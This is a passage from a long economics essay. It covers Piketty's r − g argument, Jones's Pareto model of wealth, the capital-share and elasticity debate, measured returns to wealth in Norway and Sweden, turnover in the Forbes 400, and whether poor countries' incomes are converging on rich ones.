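Everyone in the model earns the return r, pays a fraction τ (tau) of their wealth in tax each year and consumes a fraction α (alpha). Nobody has any labour income. Average wealth per person grows at g, which here means growth per person, so each fortune grows relative to the average at r − g − τ − α. Every person has the same chance d of dying in any year, the population grows at rate n, and newborns share the wealth of the dead equally. A fraction n + d of the population is therefore new each year, and the fraction older than x years is e^(−(n + d) × x). Combining the two gives a Pareto tail with

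η = (r − g − τ − α) / (n + d)

where η (eta) is one divided by the Pareto exponent, so a higher η means more inequality. The richest 1% own a share of 100^(η − 1).

Take the tax and consumption rates from the one-fortune example, with population growth of 1% and a death rate of 2%:

| r − g | η | Share of the richest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.33 | 5% |
| 3.5 points | 0.50 | 10% |
| 4 points | 0.67 | 22% |
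| 4.5 points | 0.83 | 46% |
| 5 points | 1.00 | 100% |

One extra point of r − g more than quadruples the top 1% share, and a second raises it to 100%. Piketty's own simulations are also sensitive to r − g. When families differ at random in how much they save, raising r − g from 2 to 3 points raises the average wealth of people above any high threshold from 2.28 to 3.25 times that threshold. He equates this with a rise in the top 1% share from 20–30%, as in Europe or the United States today, to 50–60%, as in Europe before 1914. But those shares also depend on how wealth is distributed below the tail. If a Pareto distribution with the same ratios covered everyone, the top 1% shares would be 13% and 24%.

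The distribution in Jones's model is stationary because death keeps breaking up fortunes. Steindl's derivation for cities and firms works the same way, with new entrants in place of newborns. In the first row of the table, only one fortune in a thousand has lasted 230 years, and it has grown to ten times its starting size relative to the average. One in a million has lasted 460 years and grown to a hundred times its starting size on the same measure. No person lives that long, but a dynasty that keeps its wealth together might. The distribution keeps its shape only while η is below one, so surviving fortunes must outgrow the average by less than the rate at which new people arrive.

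Even Europe in 1910 was below that line. Its top 1% share of 60% implies an η of about 0.89, or a Pareto exponent of 1.12. That is close to the exponent for American firms, at which the largest of several million firms would typically have about 3% of the total. No family was near dominance, but the richest 1% together owned most of the wealth, so the balance depended on their not acting together.

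The formula's sensitivity makes it hard to test against history. With n + d at 3%, a drop of only half a percentage point in r − g − τ − α is enough to cut the top share from 60% to 27%. A small change in r − g could therefore explain the great levelling of the twentieth century, but so could a small change in taxes or saving. The historical figures for r are far too imprecise to distinguish between these explanations. Madsen (2017) objects that Piketty's analysis rests on very few observations, uses bond rates as a proxy for r, and fixes r at 4.5% for the earliest period.

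The model also has an internal problem, because r, g, taxes and consumption affect one another. When Jones accounts for this, r − g − τ − α always equals n, the rate of population growth. Inequality then arises only because newborns outnumber the dead, so each starts with less than the average wealth. If the population stopped growing, everyone would have the same wealth, however far r was above g. Faster population growth therefore increases inequality instead of reducing it.

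In this version, the effect of a wealth tax on inequality depends on how the government uses the revenue. If the government spends it on public services, the tax slows the growth of every fortune and of the average equally, so inequality doesn't change. If the government returns it in equal sums, a 0.5% tax halves η at the top, from a third to a sixth. Jones concludes that the link between r − g and top wealth has a firm basis in theory but is more fragile than the simple formula implies. The model can't settle the matter because it leaves out lucky investments and differences in how much people save, both of which make real fortunes more unequal.

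### Does a larger r − g go with more inequality?

Acemoglu and Robinson directly compared r − g with the share of national income going to the richest 1%, using data on up to 28 countries going back to 1870. Because r is hard to measure, they used three versions. For the first, they assumed that all countries face the same world interest rate, so that only differences in growth matter. The second was government bond yields minus inflation, and the third was an estimate of the return on capital in each economy. They ran the comparison on yearly data and on ten- and twenty-year intervals, after removing fixed differences between countries and changes common to all of them.

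A higher r − g was not associated with a significantly higher top share in any of the main comparisons. With bond yields and yearly data, the relationship was significantly negative. According to Madsen, Carlos Góes reached almost the same conclusion in 2016, using capital's share of income to measure inequality.

This is fair evidence against r − g as a guide to inequality over a decade or two, but weaker evidence against Jones's formula or Piketty's 2015 position. Both of those concern the concentration of wealth, while the regressions measure income. A fortune that grows one percentage point a year faster than the average gains only 22% on it in twenty years, so the effect could take several generations to show. Removing changes common to all countries also removes part of the effect of the world wars, which are central to Piketty's history. Piketty also attributes most of the rise in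 top American incomes between 1980 and 2010 to earnings, which he says have little to do with r − g. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that a higher r probably increases inequality, but think other forces matter more.

They mainly object that Piketty treats politics as an interruption to economic laws. They argue that institutions and inequality shape each other. In the United States, anger at the industrial fortunes of the late nineteenth century helped produce antitrust law and a federal income tax. In his replies, Piketty accepts much of this and describes political shocks as largely a product of inequality and development.

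If that is right, politics can act as a mean-reverting force, because a wider gap provokes a stronger reaction. But this force is unreliable, because a government that answers to the richest people is unlikely to tax them more as they get richer. While American reformers were curbing monopolies, inequality in Mexico kept rising under the authoritarian president Porfirio Díaz until revolution and civil war broke out in 1910.

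### Capital's share of income

The debate so far concerns how wealth is divided among its owners. A second dispute is about how income is divided between owners and workers. That split matters for economic power because the richest tenth of Americans hold about three quarters of the country's wealth.

Piketty's argument starts from two equations:

capital's share of income = r × (capital / yearly income)

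capital / yearly income = saving rate / growth rate

The first is true by definition. The second describes where the ratio of capital to income settles if people save a constant share of their income, after replacing capital that wears out. If they save 10% and the economy grows by 2% a year, capital settles at five years' income, and at a return of 5% its owners receive 25% of all income. If growth falls to 1%, capital rises to ten years' income, and the owners' share doubles to 50% if the return stays at 5%.

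In 2014, Per Krusell and Tony Smith objected to the assumption about saving. As capital accumulates, more of it wears out each year. People who replaced what wore out and also kept adding new capital worth 10% of their income would have to set aside an ever larger share of what they produce, and eventually nearly all of it. If total saving, including replacement, is instead a constant share of output, capital rises much less. In Jones's example, depreciation is 7% a year and total growth is 3%. If growth stopped, the ratio of capital to output would rise by about 40%, whereas in Piketty's equation it would rise without limit. The objection is weaker for land, which does not wear out, and for houses, which wear out slowly.

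The other doubtful assumption is that the return stays at 5% while capital doubles relative to income. Whether it does depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labour. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of ovens and mixers. If bakeries then use 10% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is one. It is about 0.5 if they use 5% more, and about two if they use 20% more.

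The same elasticity determines what happens when the amount of equipment changes first. If it is 0.5, bakeries will take on 10% more equipment per worker only if the return on equipment falls by about 20% relative to wages. The owners then have 10% more capital, but each unit earns about 20% less relative to wages, so their income falls relative to the workers'. Accumulation is therefore self-correcting when the elasticity is below one, but above one, returns fall too slowly to offset the extra capital and the owners' share of income keeps growing.

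In Piketty's example, growth falls from 2% to 1% and capital rises from five to ten years' income. At the start, the return is 5%, capital's share of income is 25% and r − g is 3 percentage points.

| Elasticity of substitution | New return | Capital's new share | New r − g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 13% | 0.3 points |
| 1 | 2.5% | 25% | 1.5 points |
| 1.5 | 3.1% | 31% | 2.1 points |
| 2 | 3.5% | 35% | 2.5 points |
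| 4 | 4.2% | 42% | 3.2 points |

In this example, an elasticity a little above one is enough for slower growth to raise capital's share, but r − g still falls unless the elasticity is above 3.1. The pessimistic claim about r − g therefore requires a much stronger condition than the claim about capital's share. Piketty (2016), in *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution*, agrees that slower growth has a "fundamentally ambiguous" effect on r − g.

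This correction also has a limited effect on the balance of power. A lower return restrains owners as a group, but it applies to large and small fortunes alike, so it does not help the small ones catch up.

### What the estimates show

Most estimates of the elasticity are below one. Acemoglu and Robinson cite many short-run estimates well below one, and two studies by the economist Robert Chirinko, one co-written, that found the same in the long run. The one recent exception they name is a study by Karabarbounis and Neiman, which compared countries over long periods. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the difference may come from technology, because firms given enough time invent new ways to use capital when it becomes cheap.

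High elasticities are still less likely once depreciation is subtracted. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, Rognlie (2015) points out that most studies measure capital income before depreciation, but owners can spend or reinvest only what is left after it. Suppose a machine earns 12% of its value a year and loses 7% to wear, for a net return of 5%. If adding more machines lowers the gross return to 9%, it has fallen by a quarter, but the net return has fallen by 60%, to 2%. The net elasticity is therefore always lower than the gross one, and Piketty's account of capital's share requires a net elasticity above one.

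Rognlie also examined the sources of capital income in the G7 countries between 1948 and 2010. Income from housing rose from about 3% of net private income to 9%, while income from all other capital fell from 23% to 20%. Capital's share outside housing fell until the 1970s and then recovered, but the value of capital did not follow the same pattern. He concludes that the long-term rise in capital's share came from scarce land and expensive construction rather than from the accumulation of more capital.

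Rognlie's calculations suggest that business profits have recovered since the 1970s because of markups, the margin between firms' prices and their costs. Solow (2015), whose growth model underlies much of this debate, considered this the paper's most exciting result but did not believe the figures. The figures imply that profits from markups averaged about zero after the war, and that capital earned an ordinary return of about 13% a year. If markups are the cause, the owners' gains depend on how much competition firms face, so new entrants or antitrust enforcement could reduce those gains even if nobody saved less.

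The history of land rents shows the risk of projecting any of these trends far ahead. In 1817, after British rents had risen quickly, David Ricardo predicted that landowners would take a growing share of national income. Rents were then around 20% of national income. By 1910 they were about 2%, as Jones notes, while income from other capital had grown. But the concentration of wealth in Britain was still near its peak in 1910, and in Jones's model, inequality doesn't depend on whether people accumulate land or machines.

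Piketty says that an elasticity above one was never his "favored interpretation" of recent decades. He prefers an account with several sectors, in which property prices, energy and the bargaining power of workers all affect capital's share. He thereby concedes much of Rognlie's point about housing. He also weakens the mechanism behind his warning about the future, because rising house prices need not continue the way compound growth does.

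Solow thought the elasticity might not capture the full effect of falling returns. When returns fall, goods that take a lot of capital to make become cheaper, and people may buy more of them. The economy can then absorb more capital even if no factory or bakery changes its methods, and returns fall less than studies of production alone would suggest. He did not know how large this effect was. Brad DeLong, another discussant of Rognlie's paper, thought Rognlie was right about the present but might be wrong in fifty years if Piketty's warning came true. The existing estimates cannot rule that out, since they come from economies in which machines still needed people to work with them.

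## Private wealth: measured returns and turnover among the rich

The debate over r and g usually treats r as a single rate that everyone earns. Piketty thought that large fortunes earn more than small ones, which would make λ positive in the gap equation. Part of his evidence came from American universities, which publish figures on their investments. Between 1980 and 2010, endowments below $100 million earned an average of 6.2% a year after inflation and management costs. Those above $1 billion earned 8.8%, and Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2%. A gap of four points a year triples the ratio between two endowments in about 30 years, before spending and donations. But universities don't die or divide their money among children, so their endowments are a poor guide to family fortunes.

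### Returns in Norway and Sweden

Norway has a wealth tax, so its tax records show what people own as well as what they earn. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) uses these records to calculate every taxpayer's returns from 2005 to 2015. Annual returns were 18 percentage points higher for people at the 90th percentile of net worth than for people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax.

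Those figures are a poor measure of how much faster the wealth of the rich grows than everyone else's, because people at the 10th percentile owe more than they own, and interest on their debts makes their returns very negative. For financial assets alone, the difference in returns between the 10th and 90th percentiles was only 1.6 percentage points. Among people with positive net worth, returns still rose with wealth, and rose fastest in the top fifth. This was mainly because richer people owned more of the country's private businesses, which returned an average of 10.4% a year.

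Over the eleven years, a dollar grew to about $2.40 for people who ended in the top 0.1%, and to $1.50 for people who ended at the 75th percentile, a difference in growth of about four percentage points a year. This gap overstates the advantage of being rich, because some people were in the top 0.1% in 2015 only as a result of their high returns.

Fagereng and colleagues separate two reasons why returns and wealth go together. Some people earn more at any level of wealth, which is called type dependence and acts like a lasting edge, δ. Wealth may also raise its owner's return, an effect called scale dependence that acts like a positive λ. Both effects seem to contribute, because when the study followed the same people as their wealth changed, a move from the 10th to the 90th percentile raised their return by 11 percentage points, compared with 18 across different people. The lasting differences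 between individuals were large, with a standard deviation of five or six points. They appeared even in insured bank deposits, which carry no risk, partly because better-educated people chose banks that paid more interest.

Children inherit little of this edge. On average, each percentage point of a father's lasting advantage in annual returns went with only 0.13 points for his child. If a father beats the average by five points a year for 35 years, his relative wealth grows 5.8-fold. His child's expected edge of 0.65 points would add about 26% over the next 35 years, and the grandchild's would add about 3%. This calculation includes nothing that would reduce the lead the father built. The link between generations is probably stronger than this estimate, because eleven years of noisy returns make it look weaker.

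Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020), in *Rich Pickings?*, examined the assets and debts of every Swedish household from 2000 to 2007. Actual returns over a few years depend heavily on luck, so they used standard models of asset prices to estimate what each household could expect to earn given the risks it took. The expected return on net wealth was 4.5 to 5 percentage points above the risk-free rate for households between the 30th and 90th percentiles of net wealth, and 8.3 points above it for the richest 0.01%.

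They concluded that most of this extra return was compensation for taking market-wide risk, and they found no sign that the rich were better at picking investments. They reached the same conclusion about American charitable foundations, where the larger ones earned more only because they held more in shares. That casts some doubt on the idea that the biggest university endowments owed their returns to better managers.

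The two studies reach different conclusions about skill partly because they measure private businesses differently. The Norwegian study divides a firm's accounting profit by its value for tax purposes, whereas the Swedish one estimates what the firm would sell for. Norwegian households also own few listed shares, so market risk explains less of their returns. The Swedish data do support the Norwegian finding that wealth itself raises returns. Within pairs of twins, the richer twin had a higher expected return, and the link between wealth and expected return was as strong as in the whole population.

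A group that earns a higher return gains share whether the return rewards skill or risk, so the distinction makes little difference at first to a balance of economic power. But risk affects how long a particular family stays ahead. In Sweden, the wealth of the top 0.01% had a yearly volatility of 27.5% from risks specific to each household, such as the fate of one family company. A fortune that gains 27.5% one year and loses 27.5% the next is down by 7.6%, or about 3.8% a year. At the 6% volatility typical of the ninth decile, the loss is only 0.2% a year. If these risks continued every year, they would cancel roughly all of the 3.5-point advantage for the typical top fortune. The group's total wealth would still grow faster, because a few members would do extremely well.

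The advantage also depends on others being unable or unwilling to make the same investments. *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* (2026) uses a model in which only the wealthy can invest in innovative private firms, and attributes between half and two thirds of the rise in the top 1% share since 1979 to this exclusive access. If so, letting small investors into the same firms would slow the growth of wealth inequality.

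### The original Forbes 400

*Forbes* magazine has listed the 400 richest Americans since 1982. Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015), in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, counted 297 families on the first list and only 69 of them on the 2014 list. That is a loss of about 4.5% of the remaining families each year. The 69 families held 39% of the 2014 list's wealth.

Zheng (2021) reports that about 10% of members drop off the list each year, yet 20% of the 1982 members had family on it in 2018. If a tenth of the remaining original families had left for good each year, only 2% would still have been there. Many of those who drop off each year must therefore be recent arrivals, or people near the cut-off who later return.

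A family could double its real wealth between 1982 and 2014 and still drop off the Forbes 400, because the inflation-adjusted wealth needed to join rose eightfold. Arnott and colleagues estimate that the fortunes of the families on the 1982 list grew about sixfold on average, or 5.9% a year. An investor with 60% in American shares and 40% in bonds, who paid no tax and spent nothing, would have earned 11% a year and multiplied the money by 28. Arnott and colleagues conclude that spending, taxes, gifts and bad investments steadily return great fortunes to society.

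But they compare the families with a very high benchmark. They describe the 11% as a real return, although both it and the 5.9% are before inflation. The American economy grew about fivefold over the same period, also before inflation, so the original families as a group roughly kept up with it or gained slightly. The portfolio's return exceeded the economy's growth by nearly six percentage points a year, and the families' deductions used up about five of those points. The sixfold estimate follows families only until they leave the list, so it may overstate their gains. It also covers one of the best periods in history for shares and bonds.

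Older fortunes did much worse. Arnott and colleagues estimate that the fortunes of the richest families of 1918 shrank by about 4% a year relative to output per head from 1918 to 2014. John D. Rockefeller's fortune equaled 2% of American output in 1918. His grandson David, the only Rockefeller on the 2014 list, had about $3 billion, less than 0.02% of output.

Part of that decline occurs because families divide their fortunes among heirs, not because they lose them. There are now hundreds of Rockefellers, and *Forbes* lists mostly individuals. A family whose heirs each fall just short of the cut-off disappears from the list, even if their combined wealth would rank near the top. If those heirs vote their shares together, the list omits a large economic actor.

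### Incumbents and new arrivals

The richest 400 can gain wealth share as a group even while individual families drop out. Gomez (2023), in *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares*, splits the growth of a top group's share into three parts: how much faster the wealth of people already in the group grows than the economy, the gain when rising fortunes replace falling ones, and the effect of deaths and population growth.

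Replacement raises the richest group's share of wealth even if nobody has an advantage. For example, ten people might have $1 billion each and another ten $900 million each. If half of each group gains 20% in a year and the other half loses 20%, the twenty people together are no richer, but the ten richest now have $11.4 billion instead of $10 billion, because five people from the second group have overtaken five from the first. Random growth concentrates an industry by the same process.

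The replacement of incumbents by newcomers accounts for about half of the recent rise in the Forbes 400's share of wealth. In *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality*, a 2019 draft of the same research, Gomez found that since 1983 growth in incumbents' wealth had raised the share by 1.9% a year and replacement had raised it by 2.3%. The split varies by period. *Decomposing the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* (2018) attributes most of the rise between 1982 and 1994 to individual gains and losses, and most of the rise between 1995 and 2015 to incumbents' growth. The split also depends on how many years separate the lists being compared. Zheng attributes about half of the rise to new entrants over short periods but more than 80% over long ones, because someone who joined in 1995 counts as an incumbent when 1996 is compared with 1995, but as a new entrant when it is compared with 1982.

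If incumbents' wealth kept growing 1.9 percentage points a year faster than the economy, their share of the economy would double in 36 years, but this advantage may not last. In the supplement to the 2023 paper, Gomez shows that incumbents' relative growth in one year does not predict their growth in the next, much like stock market returns. In these data, a long run of good years for stocks would look the same as a permanent advantage.

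The advantage also seems to belong mainly to founders. Among the very richest members of the Forbes 400, Arnott and colleagues found that founders lost 1.1% a year relative to the rest of the list, their children 3.2% and their grandchildren 6%. If we add Gomez's two figures, the list was gaining about 4% a year on the economy. On that rough comparison, founders' fortunes grew about three points a year faster than the economy and their children's about one point faster, while their grandchildren's grew about two points slower.

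### Why top shares rise so fast

Gabaix, Lasry, Lions and Moll showed in *The Dynamics of Inequality* (2016) that random growth explains the long Pareto tail of the wealth distribution but not how quickly it has changed. In standard random-growth models, a change in taxes or returns takes far too long to affect the top of the distribution.

The reason is easiest to see in Jones's model of births, deaths and steady growth. If r − g rises overnight from three points to four, with taxes and consumption unchanged, the richest 1%'s share of wealth should eventually rise from about 5% to 22%. But it rises by less than half a percentage point in the first 30 years, and reaches about 8% after a century and 16% after two. The extra growth raises all existing large fortunes by the same percentage, so the ratios between them don't change. The distribution becomes more unequal only as people who started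 building wealth after the change grow rich enough to join the top, which takes generations.

Actual top shares have changed within a few decades. Fagereng and colleagues explain that Gabaix and his co-authors could match that speed by combining lasting differences between people (type dependence) with scale dependence. Type dependence speeds up the change because a few people whose fortunes grow very fast can reach the top within one lifetime. With scale dependence, if every gap between fortunes widens by 2% a year (λ = +0.02), the top of the distribution starts to stretch immediately, and the change that took centuries in Jones's model takes about 35 years.

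According to *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy*, the richest 0.1% of households aged 50–54 had 124 times the average wealth, up from about seven times the average in their mid-twenties. Their wealth had grown more than ten percentage points a year faster than the average for almost three decades. These households were selected because they ended up rich, and many others with similar starts will have fallen behind.

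Top wealth shares can change quickly even if no one has a permanent edge. Atkeson and Irie (2022), in *Rapid Dynamics of Top Wealth Shares and Self-Made Fortunes*, show that in a random-growth model this happens only if people create new fortunes quickly. In their account, a few families that keep most of their money in one risky company drive much of this change. Most of these investments bring ordinary returns or losses, but the rare successes transform the top of the distribution. This fits the high volatility in the Swedish data and implies more turnover than a model in which the same families keep winning.

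### Pooling and sharing wealth

Berman, Peters and Adamou (2016), in *Far from equilibrium*, ask whether the wealth distribution is heading towards any stable shape at all. In their model, everyone's wealth grows at the same average rate with random shocks. Each year everyone also pays a fraction τ of their wealth into a pool, which then pays everyone an equal amount. (This τ is a net transfer, unlike the tax rate τ in Jones's formula.) A person's yearly change in wealth is therefore

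average growth + random growth − τ × (own wealth − average wealth)

If τ is negative, the payments run the other way. Everyone pays the same fixed amount, and the pool pays it out in proportion to wealth, much as tenants' rents go to whoever owns the buildings. The effect on a person's growth rate depends on how rich they are:

| Wealth relative to the average | τ = +2% | τ = −2% |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | +18 points | −18 points |
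| Half | +2 points | −2 points |
| Average | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times | −1.8 points | +1.8 points |
| 1,000 times | −2.0 points | +2.0 points |

A positive τ produces a stationary distribution with a Pareto tail, because it slows the growth of large fortunes and speeds up the growth of small ones. It can also limit the share of a family with a lasting growth advantage. If one family would otherwise outgrow everyone else by three points a year, a τ of 2% makes its share of total wealth level off at a third. At that share, the levy lowers the family's growth by two points and its payments raise everyone else's by one, which cancels the advantage. In general, the share of a family with advantage δ settles at 1 − τ/δ, so keeping it below half requires a τ of more than δ/2.

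When τ is negative, wealth has no stationary distribution. People above the average pull further ahead of it, and people below it fall further behind. The poor eventually fall into debt, and the fixed payments make their debts grow without limit. Random growth widens the spread further. The distribution doesn't stabilize at τ = 0 either, because only random growth remains.

Berman and colleagues then calculated the τ that would reproduce the measured top wealth shares in the United States each year from 1917 to 2012. After smoothing, τ was negative during the stock market boom of the 1920s and positive from the New Deal until the mid-1980s, peaking at about 2% a year. It then turned negative and fell further. Even at that peak rate, the distribution would have needed about 50 years to approach its stable shape. Their later paper, *Wealth Inequality and the Ergodic Hypothesis*, reports the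 same pattern.

The main weakness is how they measure random growth. They use the volatility of the Dow Jones share index, which averaged 16% a year. But an index reflects movements that affect many shareholders together, while the model depends on differences between one person's luck and another's. They report similar results for any volatility between 10% and 20%. However, the Swedish figure for the top 0.01% is 27.5%, and at that level random growth spreads fortunes about three times as fast as at 16%. Some of what they attribute to a negative τ could therefore be luck.

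τ also absorbs everything else that the model leaves out, including higher returns for the rich, differences in saving and changes in share prices. A negative value therefore need not mean that the poor are paying the rich. It describes a period in which all these forces together pulled fortunes apart. The sign has changed more than once in a century, so the lack of a stationary distribution under recent conditions is not a forecast that concentration will rise for ever.

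### Top shares today

American wealth has continued to concentrate since those estimates ended. In the Federal Reserve's quarterly accounts, the richest 1% of households held about 23% of household wealth in 1989 and just under 32% in the third quarter of 2025. Their wealth therefore grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. At that pace, the top 1% would hold half of the total in around 60 years, though many of the households would be new to the group.

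According to the *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth hold three quarters of the world's personal wealth. The richest 0.001% hold more than 6%, up from almost 4% in 1995, which implies that the group's wealth grew roughly 1.5 percentage points a year faster than the world's total. The group has fewer than 60,000 adults, who each hold on average about 0.0001% of the world's wealth.

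## Countries: catch-up and convergence

New firms replace old ones and heirs divide large fortunes, but countries seldom disappear, so turnover does much less to limit the gaps between them. A balance among countries can last only if something slows the leaders or speeds up the followers as a lead widens.

Economists have mostly looked for such a force in income per head rather than total output. Catch-up in income per head would still favour a balance. If income per head were the same everywhere, each country's share of world output would equal its share of world population, and even India, the most populous country, has less than a fifth of the world's people.

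### Why poorer countries should grow faster

Robert Solow's 1956 growth model predicts catch-up because capital earns more where it is scarce. A farm's first tractor adds more to the harvest than its tenth. In a standard version of the model, output per worker rises with the cube root of capital per worker. If one country has an eighth as much capital per worker as another, it produces half as much per worker, which is four times as much output per unit of capital.

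Suppose both countries save 21% of their output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and better technology makes each worker 2% more effective every year. In the rich country, capital equals three years' output, so saving adds 7% to the capital stock. After wear, capital grows by 2% a year, and so does output per worker. In the poor country, capital equals only nine months' output, so the same saving rate adds 28%. Its capital grows by 23% and its output by about 9%. As the poor country accumulates capital, each addition yields less, and its growth falls towards 2% while its income approaches the rich country's.

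The two incomes become equal only because the countries save alike and use the same technology. A country that saves little, or whose government often seizes factories, heads for a lower level of income and may already have reached it. Economists therefore distinguish unconditional convergence, in which poorer countries grow faster on average with no adjustment for such differences, from conditional convergence, in which they grow faster after an adjustment for differences in investment, schooling and the like. In the gap equation, conditional convergence means λ is negative but lasting edges keep incomes apart. Conditional convergence would be enough to limit how far one country can get ahead, as long as the edges themselves don't grow.

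The classic estimate is that income gaps close by about 2% a year. Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1992), in *Convergence*, found this rate among the 48 contiguous US states. Across countries, they found convergence only after adjusting for school enrolment and government consumption, again at about 2% a year. At that rate, half of a gap closes in 35 years, as in the earlier example of the gap equation.

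Solow's model predicts much faster convergence. Under standard assumptions, it closes about 6.6% of a gap each year, which halves the gap in ten or eleven years, according to *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002). Barro and Sala-i-Martin could fit the model to their data only by assuming that the return on capital falls very slowly as capital accumulates.

### Divergence from 1870 to 1990

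Few poor countries have income statistics from the nineteenth century, so Lant Pritchett (1996) used the minimum income needed for survival to calculate the fastest they could have grown. American income per head rose about 4.5-fold between 1870 and 1960. For Ethiopia to have kept pace, its income per head in 1870 would have had to be around $60 a year in 1985 prices, less than a quarter of its 1960 level. Pritchett estimated that a population could not survive on much less than $250, so Ethiopia must have grown more slowly than the United States.

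In *Divergence, Big Time*, Pritchett (1997) used the same reasoning to put a limit on past incomes in other poor countries, and concluded that the ratio between the richest and poorest countries' incomes rose from about 9:1 in 1870 to 45:1 in 1990. That fivefold increase corresponds to a growth differential of 1.3 percentage points a year for 120 years, about as long as any growth differential on record has lasted.

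Today's rich countries did not drift apart in this way. Between 1870 and 1960 their income per head grew by an average of 1.54% a year, with a standard deviation of only 0.33 percentage points, and the five richest in 1870 grew most slowly. A country whose growth rate was one standard deviation above the average gained about 35% on the average income in 90 years. The growth rates are this uniform partly because the sample includes only countries that ended up rich, which leaves out those that started well and then fell behind, as Argentina did. Even so, long-run growth rates differed little among the countries most able to compete with one another.

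Economists in the early 1990s tested for unconditional convergence in data from 1960 onwards and found none. If anything, rich countries grew slightly faster. Some economists then studied conditional convergence, while others turned to models in which poor countries are stuck in a poverty trap, or in which returns never fall and leads can grow for ever.

### A change after 1990

Thirty years of additional data have changed the result. Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, used the Penn World Table, a standard data set that adjusts incomes for differences in prices. They left out very small countries and those that depend almost entirely on natural resources. They then compared each country's income per head with its growth over the following ten years, and repeated the comparison for starting years from 1960 to 2007. Mendez, in a replication also titled *Converging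 to Convergence*, lists the results:

| Ten years starting in | Countries | Growth advantage of a country 2.7 times as rich as another (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 109 | +0.53 |
| 1970 | 137 | −0.08 |
| 1980 | 137 | +0.11 |
| 1990 | 160 | −0.13 |
| 2000 | 160 | −0.65 |
| 2007 | 160 | −0.76 |

A gap of one in natural logarithms is a ratio of about 2.7. Only the figures for 1960, 2000 and 2007 differ from zero by more than chance would explain. Rich countries grew faster in the 1960s, and poor countries have grown faster since about 2000. At the latest rate, closing half of a gap would take about 90 years.

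Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, reached a similar conclusion but found even slower convergence. Across 124 countries between 2000 and 2019, about 0.4% of the gap closed each year. At that rate, half the gap would take 170 years to close. They excluded oil exporters and countries with fewer than a million people, and covered the whole period at once.

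Their figures also show which countries changed pace. "Low-income" here means less than about 8% of the American level, and "high-income" more than about a third of it:

| Average growth in income per head | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income countries | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Middle-income countries | 3.0% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
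| High-income countries | 3.5% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

Patel and colleagues attribute most of the change to faster growth in poorer countries. Growth rates rose across almost the whole range of those countries, so there were more successes as well as fewer disasters. In the 1980s, 42% of low-income countries became poorer, compared with 16% in the 2010s. But disasters do not explain the trend since 1990, which hardly changes when Kremer and colleagues exclude them. Kremer and colleagues also give more weight than Patel and colleagues to the slowdown in rich countries. Their last ten-year period begins in 2007, just before a financial crisis that hit those countries hard, so the figure of −0.76 probably overstates lasting convergence.

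Slower growth at the top may have more than one cause. Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates the income that each country's investment, demography and schooling would support. Countries above that level tend to grow slowly afterwards. Imam attributes close to a third of all convergence between 1960 and 2019 to rich countries slipping back because the conditions supporting their income have worsened. A leader's decline makes nobody richer, but it narrows the gap in economic power as effectively as a follower's rise.

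Faster growth in poor countries does not guarantee that the spread of incomes narrows, because new gaps open while old ones close. Twenty years of catch-up have done little more than stop the spread from widening. In Mendez's figures, a country one standard deviation above the average had 2.6 times the average income in 1960, 3.4 times in 2000 and 3.2 times in 2017 (with averages taken in logarithms). The standard deviation of log income was 1.22 in 2000, and catch-up alone would have reduced it to 1.14 by 2010. But countries' ten-year growth rates typically differ from the average by about 2.8 percentage points a year, which is enough to raise it to 1.17, the figure Mendez reports for 2010. Patel and colleagues found no meaningful narrowing.

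### What changed, and whether anything did

Kremer and colleagues attribute the shift to changes in the characteristics that economists once thought separated rich countries from poor ones. Between 1985 and 2015, poor countries became more like rich ones in schooling, tariffs, inflation, democracy and many other respects. These characteristics also became worse predictors of growth. In 1985, a country one standard deviation above the average for political rights could be expected to grow 0.6 percentage points a year faster over the next decade than others with the same income. By 2005 that advantage had almost disappeared.

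Both changes matter because the difference between unconditional and conditional convergence equals the product of two slopes: how strongly a characteristic is associated with income, and how strongly it is associated with growth among countries of equal income. If rich countries are more democratic and democracies grow faster, democracy gives rich countries a growth advantage that masks the underlying catch-up. For one common measure of democracy, Mendez calculates that this advantage fell from 0.44 points a year in 1985 to 0.04 in 2005. Conditional convergence itself showed no clear trend. On this account, the underlying tendency to catch up was present throughout, but the advantages that had offset it shrank.

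Kremer and colleagues don't know why these growth advantages faded. Terrible institutions may ruin growth while mediocre ones do little harm, so that getting rid of the worst was enough to shrink the advantages. Or the old results may have been flukes, since economists tested dozens of characteristics on about a hundred countries.

Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, think that the apparent change is a statistical artefact. They allow each country its own long-run level of income. About 88% of countries tend to return to that level when their income rises above or falls below it, typically closing 4% of the gap each year. This tendency has not clearly strengthened or weakened over the decades. A comparison that ignores these levels finds little or no convergence, because countries close to their own levels grow at similar rates whether they are rich or poor. They show that the size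 of this bias varies over time and accounts for the trend that Kremer and colleagues found. They also dispute that institutions matter less than before. They estimate that a move to democracy raises income per head by about 20% over 25 years, and that this effect has not weakened.

Kremer and colleagues accept the calculation but reply that, if each country has its own income level, the important question is whether those levels are converging, which the calculation sets aside. They find that the levels have been converging since 1990. The levels are also very persistent, with a correlation above 0.95 from one decade to the next. Both findings can hold because incomes can stay in almost the same order while the gaps between them narrow slightly. A country that strays from its usual level tends to return to it much faster than the levels themselves converge. This protects a balance of economic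 power against temporary booms and slumps, but hardly at all against a country with a lasting advantage.

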